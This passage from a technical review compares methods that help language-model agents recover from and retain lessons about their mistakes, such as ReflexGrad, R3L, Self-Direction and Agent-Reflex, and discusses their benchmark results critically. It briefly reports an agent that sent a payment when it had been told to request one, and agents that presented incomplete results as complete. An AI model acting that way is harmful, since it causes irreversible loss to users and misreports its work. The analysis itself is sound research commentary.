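In the keychain episode, the agent corrected its mistake but had too few steps left to benefit. The main experiments allowed 15 steps, so a diagnosis at step 5 left only 10 more. A second trial would have helped, because an agent that remembered which three rooms had no lamp could have started elsewhere. ReflexGrad clears its memory at the end of each episode, so it loses both the diagnosis and the search results.

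In an earlier design, the developers carried memories into later trials, and the model read them while splitting a new task into subgoals. Success fell from about 78% to about 0%. The developers had instructed the model to learn from failures, but the prompt contained records of successes, so the model wrote subgoals for the wrong task.

### What does each part contribute?

The paper tested the two parts separately and together on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The figures for GPT-5 are averages over ten runs.

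| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 46.3 |
| Diagnosis and replanning only | 53.0 |
| Frequent refinement only | 69.4 |
| Both | 88.1 |

Diagnosis and refinement work much better together. Diagnosis alone reduced failures by about an eighth, but adding it to refinement removed about three fifths of the failures that remained after refinement. This may be because a new plan helps only if the agent can carry it out, and refinement may have taught it how.

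Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 35.1% with neither part to 75.4% with both, almost the same percentage-point gain as GPT-5's. Refinement alone added roughly 26 points. Using both parts added about 7 points more than the sum of their separate gains, compared with 12 for GPT-5.

The number of model calls that the paper attributes to diagnosis is hard to reconcile with these results. The paper estimates that each diagnosis takes about five extra calls but adds only 0.75 calls to the average episode, so at most about 15% of episodes include one. Diagnosis could then raise success by at most about 15 points, yet adding it to refinement raised success by 18.7 points. Kadu and Krishnan's slides suggest that the 15% could be a share of steps instead. In that case, diagnosis happens often enough to explain the gain but adds more calls than the paper estimates.

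The results also don't show that the timing of the diagnosis matters. Success stayed between 84.3% and 88.1% when the developers varied how often the model refined the policy, how many low scores triggered a diagnosis, or the threshold for a low score. They take this as evidence that the rule is robust, but the results would look the same if timing made little difference. A better test would compare the rule with diagnoses at fixed intervals or at random times. As of July 2026, Kadu and Krishnan had designed both comparisons but not run them.

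The reflection-only version, which solved 53.0%, does not test Reflexion as Shinn and colleagues published it, because it had one attempt and no worked examples. Their agent had examples and could start again after each reflection. The reflection-only version also received its diagnosis during the episode, which makes it a form of step-wise feedback. The ablation therefore compares two kinds of advice given during an episode and does not show how either compares with reflection afterwards.

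The November 2025 version of the paper did count repeated failed actions, but in a much smaller test of nine ALFWorld tasks and with a different method, which reflected every five steps or after a failure. The loop count was 8.2 with reflection only, 3.5 with refinement only and zero with the full method.

This is encouraging, but there is reason to be cautious about the numbers. The paper doesn't explain exactly how it counted a repeat, and one comparison method has a success rate of 50%, which is impossible with a single attempt at each of nine tasks. The full method also failed without looping in five of its 18 episodes over two trials.

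### Is the extra work worth it?

ReflexGrad needs many more model calls than an agent that only acts. Besides choosing an action, the model scores every step, and each refinement takes three more calls. *ReflexGrad* compares its number of calls with those of four other methods on Qwen3-8B. Self-Refine criticises and rewrites each proposed action, while Tree of Thoughts and LATS explore several possible continuations before choosing one.

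| Method | Worked examples | Calls per task | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReflAct | 1 | about 10 | 80.6 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | about 55 | 68.7 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 1 | about 100 | 69.7 |
| LATS | 1 | about 140 | 72.7 |
| ReflexGrad | 0 | about 100 | 75.4 |

ReflexGrad beat the two search methods without using an example. But a developer who can supply one example would get a higher success rate from ReflAct, with about a tenth of the calls.

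The origin of the 80.6% is unclear. Kim and colleagues did not report it, and they tested no Qwen model. Kadu and Krishnan say they reimplemented the other three methods in the table on Qwen3-8B, but they do not say this of ReflAct. The figure equals 108 of 134 tasks, so it could come from a single new run.

*ReflexGrad* also misdescribes ReflAct as a method that recovers only across trials. ReflAct needs just one trial, so it is a direct competitor.

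The paper is also unclear about which set of tasks it used. In one place it calls the set the standard test on unfamiliar rooms, and in another it calls it a training set. The set has 26 cleaning tasks, whereas the standard test has 31. The paper's results may therefore not be directly comparable with those of other papers that used 134 tasks.

With those caveats, a worked example seems to help a great deal. GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, solved 85.1% of ALFWorld tasks with plain ReAct and one example. ReflexGrad brought GPT-5 to about the same level without an example. That makes ReflexGrad useful in an unfamiliar environment where nobody has written an example, but less impressive as a way to improve an agent that already has one.

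### Missing knowledge

The paper attributes 21 of Qwen3-8B's 33 failed tasks in one run to missing knowledge of the environment, eight to searches that did not reach the right place in time, and four to scorer errors.

The missing knowledge was often simple. In ALFWorld, the agent has to use a microwave to heat an object and a desk lamp to examine one in the light. A worked example can show this directly. Refinement and diagnosis did not supply it, because both rely on the agent's observations and the model's existing knowledge.

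The results by type of task fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B solved 20 of 22 simple placement tasks but only 13 of 22 heating tasks and 10 of 20 examination tasks. GPT-5 solved about 82% of the heating tasks and about 80% of the examination tasks, presumably because it started with more knowledge.

In early tests, the agent forgot what it had tried and repeated actions when it could see only its last five steps. The final version shows it the last 10. Showing it 20 cost more and did not improve accuracy.

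### Checking what an action needs first

Some failures have a cause, such as an unmet precondition, that the agent could have found before acting. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks the preconditions of each new goal before the agent acts on it, rather than waiting for five poor scores. It checks again after a failed action or an important change in the environment.

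The program keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. At each check, the model judges whether the current goal still serves the task and whether the agent can pursue it yet. If the goal is complete, the program removes it. If the goal no longer serves the task, the program returns to the goal below it. If a precondition is missing, the program puts it on top, and the agent deals with it first.

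The agent in the ReflAct example tried to cool a lettuce while standing at a countertop. In that case, the check could add "go to fridge 1" to the stack. Once the agent reached the fridge, the program would remove that goal and return to cooling the lettuce.

After two consecutive failures on the same goal, the model diagnoses the cause. If a precondition is missing, the program adds it to the stack. If the error is temporary, the program allows another attempt, up to a limit of eight. If the task was split up wrongly or the current path is hopeless, the program goes back one level.

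To guard against loops in planning, the program also rejects any precondition it has already proposed for the same goal and limits how often it can add preconditions or go back. Going back changes only the plan, so it doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. AppWorld has a normal set of 168 tasks and a harder set of 417. Each cell gives the success rates in per cent for ReAct, ReflAct and the Verify-Backtrack Loop, in that order.

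| Environment | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 17.3 / 22.6 / 35.7 | 48.8 / 47.6 / 50.0 | 60.1 / 61.3 / 66.1 |
| AppWorld, harder | 8.6 / 13.2 / 30.7 | 30.2 / 28.5 / 31.7 | 56.1 / 48.7 / 60.0 |
| ALFWorld | 81.3 / 86.6 / 87.3 | 85.1 / 93.3 / 94.8 | 84.3 / 86.6 / 94.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 33.2 / 37.0 / 47.4 | 50.7 / 51.7 / 57.3 | 57.8 / 66.4 / 71.6 |

The new method came first in all 12 comparisons, but some margins were tiny. In ALFWorld, it solved one more task than ReflAct with Qwen3.5-9B and two more with GPT-4o. Its largest gains were in AppWorld with Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the three models.

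Extra computation can't explain the gain on the harder AppWorld tasks. The method used about twice as many tokens per episode as ReAct, but two independent ReAct attempts with Qwen3.5-9B would solve at most about 17% of these tasks, while the method solved 30.7%. In ScienceWorld, the method used 2.4 times as many tokens as ReAct and solved 47.4% of tasks. Two ReAct attempts could solve up to 55%, so retrying might work as well there.

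The gain on AppWorld may also be partly due to a good hint about the benchmark. Many AppWorld tasks fail because the agent has not logged in. All the agents' instructions covered logging in, but only this method had a separate reminder to check for it, in the prompt for checking the main task.

Such a check can stop a loop, as it did in a payment task where the agent had to request taxi fares from its roommates and pay one of them for food. The apps rejected every call made without an access token. The ReAct agent alternated between unauthorised calls, badly formed logins and documentation searches until it ran out of steps. The ReflAct agent kept track of the overall goal but continued to make unauthorised calls. With the new method, the first rejection triggered a check, the program added logging in as a goal, and the agent finished the task.

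In another task, the ReflAct agent was supposed to request 13 dollars from someone but sent the money instead. Its reflections kept it progressing through the task but led it to the wrong action, and no later change of plan could have undone the payment.

In AppWorld, the program added a missing precondition in 34% to 94% of episodes, depending on the model and task set. It abandoned part of the plan and went back a level in only 4% to 27%. Most of these repairs therefore kept the agent's strategy and filled a gap in it.

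The agent needs both the checks and the diagnosis. With Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, success fell from 87.3% to 76.1% without the checks and to 79.9% without the diagnosis. Both are below the 81.3% for plain ReAct, so a stack of goals can lower success if the program manages it badly. The model that acts also makes these judgments, and a wrong one can make the agent pursue a precondition it doesn't need.

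Liu and colleagues do not report how often agents repeated errors. Their program already counts consecutive failures on each goal, so a comparison with ReAct would require little more than counting these failures in both agents. The payment task suggests that repetition fell, but it is a single case.

*Sentry* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. After a repair in the middle of a task, a verifier reads the steps that follow and judges whether the agent has stopped the specific behaviour that triggered the repair. If that behaviour continues, the repair counts as failed, even if the agent succeeds in general. A similar check in ReflexGrad could distinguish an agent that found the right lamp too late from one that kept trying ceiling lights.

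## Does training make the lessons last?

Training can make a lesson last longer than a written note does, but most old failures still come back. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, storing lessons in extra weights nearly doubled the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solved every time it returned to them, but it still failed at least once on about four fifths of these tasks. Other training methods raise success rates, sometimes on new kinds of task, but their results don't show which mistakes went away.

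### From the context into the weights

A written lesson may not stay in the context for long. Reflexion keeps only the last few reflections, and keeping everything soon becomes impossible. In one test from *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, the records of 101 failed episodes came to about 2.7 million tokens, ten times what the model could read at once. Even the lessons drawn from them were too long, at 362,000 tokens.

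An agent can also ignore a lesson it has read, as in CircleCat, and a lesson such as "the mug is on desk 1" applies to only one task.

Training is meant to make the agent act as if it had read the lesson. In context distillation, a common approach, the model first acts with the lesson g in its context, so its actions come from π(aₜ | cₜ, g). If the result is good, training raises π(aₜ | cₜ), the probability of the same action without the lesson. The agent then no longer needs the text, but developers can no longer read the lesson or delete it if it turns out to be wrong.

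### Retrying from the faulty step

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, use context distillation to correct an attempt from the point where it went wrong. For each task, training works as follows:

1. The model makes four attempts.
2. It diagnoses each attempt and names the pivot, the step where the problem first appeared.
3. Unless it judges the attempt fully successful, the program goes back to the pivot, and the model continues from there with the diagnosis in its context.
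4. The program removes the diagnosis and joins the new ending to the original beginning. The model trains on this combined episode as well as the original.

In the desk lamp example, the pivot would be the step where the agent walks away from desk 1 with the mug. GRPO, the training method described earlier, would penalise every step of that failed episode equally, including the search that found the mug. R3L instead gives step t the credit

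mₜÂ, where mₜ = 0 before the pivot and 1 from the pivot onwards,

and  is the episode's advantage over others in its group. The original and corrected episodes share every step before the pivot, so those steps can't explain why one did better.

The credit is still fairly coarse. All the steps after the pivot share it, so a sensible action late in a failed episode becomes less likely along with the mistake.

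R3L also triples positive advantages and gives the best episode in each group a fixed advantage of 3, so that a few successes can outweigh many failures. Taken literally, this rule would reinforce every episode in a group where all scored zero, so the software presumably handles that case separately.

This kind of credit assignment suits loops poorly because a loop may have no single faulty step. In one ALFWorld task, the agent kept revisiting the same places for 25 steps and never checked the armchair where the keychain was. The model put the pivot at the start, and the new attempt succeeded in eight steps. But when the pivot is at the start, R3L gives every step the same credit, as GRPO does.

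The table shows the percentage of retries that scored higher than the original attempt, averaged over training. DAPO is a collection of maths problems.

| Environment | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 12.8 | 73.9 |
| WebShop | 23.7 | 31.6 | 36.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 13.5 | 9.2 | 19.6 |
| DAPO | 16.4 | 10.3 | 27.1 |

Shi and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld failures usually come from separate wrong actions, which are easy to name and fix, while performance in WebShop improves more gradually. This explanation fits the results for the two Qwen models but not for Llama, which gained more from retries in WebShop than in ALFWorld. The figures also don't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of trying again.

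During training, the model got better at finding the pivot. In ALFWorld, the 7B model's choice was within one step of a reference answer in 57% of failures after 100 training updates and in 76% after 400. After 400 updates, retries succeeded 85% of the time from a correct pivot and 43% from a wrong one. Shi and colleagues call this a causal link, but some failures may be easier both to locate and to fix. Restarting the same failed episodes from deliberately wrong steps would be a better test of causation.

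The next table compares average reward after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the best result among six other training methods, followed by R3L's result.

| Environment | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.914 → 0.928 | 0.942 → 0.948 | 0.942 → 0.962 |
| WebShop | 0.614 → 0.663 | 0.723 → 0.757 | 0.725 → 0.746 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.366 → 0.385 | 0.388 → 0.403 | 0.378 → 0.398 |

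R3L led in all nine cases, mostly by small margins. With Llama-3.2-3B, it led in WebShop and ScienceWorld but scored below GRPO in ALFWorld (0.495 versus 0.521).

Credit assignment contributed little. Without it, the 1.5B model's scores in the three environments fell by only 0.007 to 0.014.

The contribution of reflection is harder to measure. R3L scored 0.928 in ALFWorld, compared with 0.894 for a version without reflection and 0.807 for GRPO with the extra weight on successes. Reflection could therefore account for 0.03 or 0.12 of R3L's score, depending on the comparison. The paper also gives different scores for what looks like the same experiment. R3L leads the best rival in ALFWorld by 0.014 in one table and by 0.074 in another.

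Shi and colleagues measured success but did not measure whether agents repeated mistakes. Their closest evidence on repetition is the step at which pivots occurred. During training, the average pivot moved from about step 2 to beyond step 6 in ALFWorld and from about step 2 to beyond step 12 in ScienceWorld, which suggests that early mistakes became rarer. In WebShop, however, the average rose to about step 4 and then fell back to about step 1.

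### A separate lesson for each failure

Self-Direction, the method in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, leaves the original model unchanged. After a failure, the model reads a shortened record of the attempt and a general reason for the failure, such as "wrong answer" or "ran out of steps", but not the correct answer. It then writes up to 24 examples, each with an instruction and a good response, that describe how to handle situations like the one that caused trouble.

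In one case, the agent had to set up a server that published two versions of a website, but it ran out of steps before the server worked. Its practice examples included checking the settings and testing the whole process from an empty folder. After training on them, it completed the task.

The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of weights called an adapter. For a weight matrix W in the original model, the adapted model uses

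W′ = W + BA,

where A and B are much smaller matrices. Training changes only B, which starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. For Qwen3.6-27B, an adapter takes up about 85 MB. Writing the examples and training on them took about eight minutes on average on one H200 graphics processor.

The program stores each adapter with a description of the task it came from. When the agent fails a task, the program looks for an adapter from a similar task or trains a new one, and the agent tries again with it. If that attempt also fails, the agent makes a final attempt without the adapter.

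An agent using Self-Direction can therefore make up to three attempts, so the fair comparison is with three plain attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks Qwen3.6-27B solved. GAIA contains research questions, Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and Claw-Eval simulates office services such as email and calendars. The MiniWoB++ tasks take place on small web pages.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Three plain attempts | Self-Direction |
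|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.8 | 49.7 | 55.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| Claw-Eval | 64.4 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| MiniWoB++ | 42 | 55 | 54 |

Self-Direction shows a clear advantage over retrying only on GAIA. Even there, seven of the 28 tasks it recovered came from the final attempt without an adapter.

A stored lesson should be more useful when the agent meets the same task again. The next table shows how many previously failed tasks the agent solved in all three later encounters. Under both methods, the agent had up to two attempts at each encounter.

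| Benchmark | Earlier failures | Plain retrying | With stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 101 | 7 | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44 | 6 | 7 |
| Claw-Eval | 40 | 5 | 8 |

Thirteen of the 17 extra tasks came from GAIA and only four from the other two benchmarks combined. The lessons also made successes more stable. With them, the agent solved 52 tasks at the first encounter and solved 35 of these (67%) again at both of the next two. With plain retrying, it solved 42 at the first encounter and 18 of these (43%) at both of the next two.

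This is direct evidence that stored lessons reduce recurrence, with two qualifications. The test counts a mistake as recurring if the agent fails the task again, even for a new reason. And in normal use, the program loads an adapter only after the agent has failed, so an agent that returns to a task a month later first tries it without the lesson and may repeat the old mistake. The lesson can help only after someone or something notices that failure.

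### Rules drawn from many episodes

Training with context distillation changes how agents act from the start, so they don't need to fail first. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agent-Reflex* with rules drawn from several attempts at each task. They argue that a correction made for one episode is too specific to help when a later episode fails in a different way.

Researchers built 557 simulated environments based on real online tools, with 60 tasks in each. To make the environments less reliable, they collected 24,510 error messages from real agent runs and inserted similar errors into the tools' replies, with a 20% chance each time. Nine models then attempted the same tasks.

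Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote rules for each environment, 1,170 in all. In a market-data service, for example, agents sometimes ignored the dates a user had asked for and presented incomplete results as complete. The resulting rule requires the agent to check every row against the requested company, dates and number of results.

Whether the agent should repeat a failed call depends on the error. After a timeout, repeating the call can make sense if the agent has checked that the first one did not go through. After a permission error, the same call will keep failing until the agent gets access.

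Training has two stages. In the first, Qwen3-8B reads a rule and either continues a failed episode from just before its first mistake or starts the task again. In other cases, a simulated user tells it what to correct. The model trains on the successful results with the rule removed but the user corrections kept, since a real agent would see them too.

The second stage is reinforcement learning without rules in the agent's context. Afterwards, the program scores each word fragment of the agent's actions with and without the relevant rule κ. For a whole action, the difference is

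Δₜ = log π(aₜ | cₜ, κ) − log π(aₜ | cₜ).

A positive value means the rule makes the action more likely. Training reinforces everything the agent wrote to some extent, but gives more weight to the parts the rule makes more likely. This turns a judgement of the whole episode into feedback on smaller parts of it.

The table shows average scores on five tool-use benchmarks and on AgentNoiseBench, which adds faulty tool replies and confusing user messages. All the methods use Qwen3-8B. Agent-R trains on corrections to individual episodes, while NoisyAgent trains in unreliable environments without written rules.

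| Method | Tool use | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| Reflexion | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Agent-R | 40.1 | 11.2 |
| NoisyAgent | 43.4 | 25.9 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 29.1 |

Dong and colleagues kept the benchmark environments separate from the training data, so the gain they measured was on new tasks. The planted noise threw the agent off course in 28.5% of runs after training, compared with 56.1% for the untrained model. The trained agent therefore handles such problems better, but the researchers did not measure whether it avoids repeating its own mistakes.

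### Do corrections from single episodes accumulate?

The results for Agent-Reflex and Agent-R seem to support the argument against corrections from single episodes. But Agent-Reflex also had 557 environments, 54,000 training episodes and a stage of reinforcement learning, so its advantage could come from any of these. The Agent-R result comes from a reproduction by Dong and colleagues, who had neither the original 8B model nor its training data.

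SEED is a closer comparison because it uses the same kind of feedback during reinforcement learning, but bases it on hindsight about single episodes. After 100 updates on the same tasks, the Agent-Reflex version did better than SEED, but it had also trained with planted errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. A clean test would use the same failures and training method, and change only whether each lesson came from one episode or several.

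Self-Direction's results are evidence against a strong version of the claim. Self-Direction trained adapters only on 28 failures from the easiest GAIA questions, then used them on 86 harder ones. Success rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, which is seven more tasks than a plain second attempt solved (43%).

A lesson could help with other tasks even when it failed on its own. One adapter came from a question about researchers' publication records and didn't solve it, but later helped with 14 other questions under the loosest rule for matching tasks. In one of them, the agent had to count the revisions to a Wikipedia article. Like the original question, this required going through every page of a long list before counting.

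Transfer was weaker when the agent worked through all the GAIA questions in random order. Across three matching rules, adapters from earlier tasks fixed 41 of 282 later failures, or 14.5%. Judging from the other GAIA results, a plain retry would have fixed roughly 10%.

Combining the lessons in one adapter worked less well than keeping them in separate adapters. A single adapter trained on many GAIA failures recovered 16.7% of them, and a larger one recovered 14.6%. Self-Direction recovered 20.8% with separate adapters alone, and 27.7% with its final plain attempt included. So an agent can build up a collection of lessons from single episodes, provided the program can find the right one. The lessons are not purely episode-specific, though, because the prompt instructs the model to write general procedures and vary the situations.

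More reflection on the same episode seems to add little. When Shi and colleagues replaced single retries in ALFWorld with chains of two or four retries, keeping total episodes fixed, R3L's score fell from 0.928 to 0.913 and 0.896 respectively. They suggest this happened because the diagnoses don't build on earlier ones. The longer chains also started from fewer different attempts, which could explain the drop.

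### Training the model that writes the reflections

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) kept the lessons as text and trained the model that writes them. This model, the reflector, reads three or five episodes and rewrites the agent's instructions. The agent then tries new tasks of the same type once each. The reflector and the agent both use Qwen2.5-7B, but training changes only the reflector's weights.

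During training, the reflector earns a reward when its new instructions help the agent on the episodes it has just read. This could encourage advice that works only for those tasks, so Shalev and colleagues tested the reflector on types of task it had not trained on. The table shows success rates (%) with reflectors that read five episodes at a time. The last four rows are from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games.

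| Task type | Original instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and place it | 13.3 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Place two objects | 27.7 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| Dark room | 35.0 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Read an item | 29.1 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Put on an item | 24.8 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| Use a wand | 10.4 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

The trained reflector did better on all six. With three episodes at a time, it did better on five and worse on the one with the wand. The skill of writing lessons therefore carried over to new types of task within the same benchmark.

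The reported gains over the original instructions are probably overstated. In each run, Shalev and colleagues tried ten sets of instructions and reported the best one's score on the same tasks they used to choose it, so some of the winners will have scored highest by luck. Both reflectors had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer.

In ALFWorld, a reflector trained only on MiniHack beat the untrained reflector on four of six task types with five episodes at a time, but did worse on all six with three. Shalev and colleagues attribute the worse results to the smaller batches, which gave the reflector fewer successes to learn from during training.

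These experiments measured whether the agent succeeded, not whether it repeated mistakes, and the agent still has to follow written instructions. A trained reflector can also give muddled advice. In an example from the cooling task, it told the agent to look in places such as the fridge, partly because it treated the task as a search for an object that was already cool. The advice could still help, because the agent needs the fridge to cool the object.

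*Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (Amin and Yildirim, 2026) describes a method that trains the same model to review its failures and to give the corrected answer without a review. For two small models, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but only on school maths, where the model doesn't act in an environment.

### Forgetting and new errors

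Changing a model's weights can damage skills it already had. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 90.2 on a set of basic tool calls. After training in unreliable environments, it scored 65.4 with NoisyAgent and 88.8 with Agent-Reflex.

Training with R3L may also cause some forgetting. After training on the DAPO maths problems, all three Qwen models scored higher with R3L than with GRPO on five other maths benchmarks. But Shi and colleagues note that trained models can score below the published results for the untrained ones, and they attribute this to a different answer format. Testing the untrained models in the same format would show whether the trained models had also lost some ability.

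Self-Direction avoids forgetting because it never changes the original weights and the agent makes its first attempt without an adapter. The risk is that the program picks the wrong lesson. With the least similar adapter available, the agent recovered only 9.6% of its GAIA failures, fewer than with a plain retry. A stricter matching rule kept the program from using adapters from unrelated benchmarks, but it leaves fewer lessons to reuse.

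None of these scores shows whether training replaced old mistakes with new ones.
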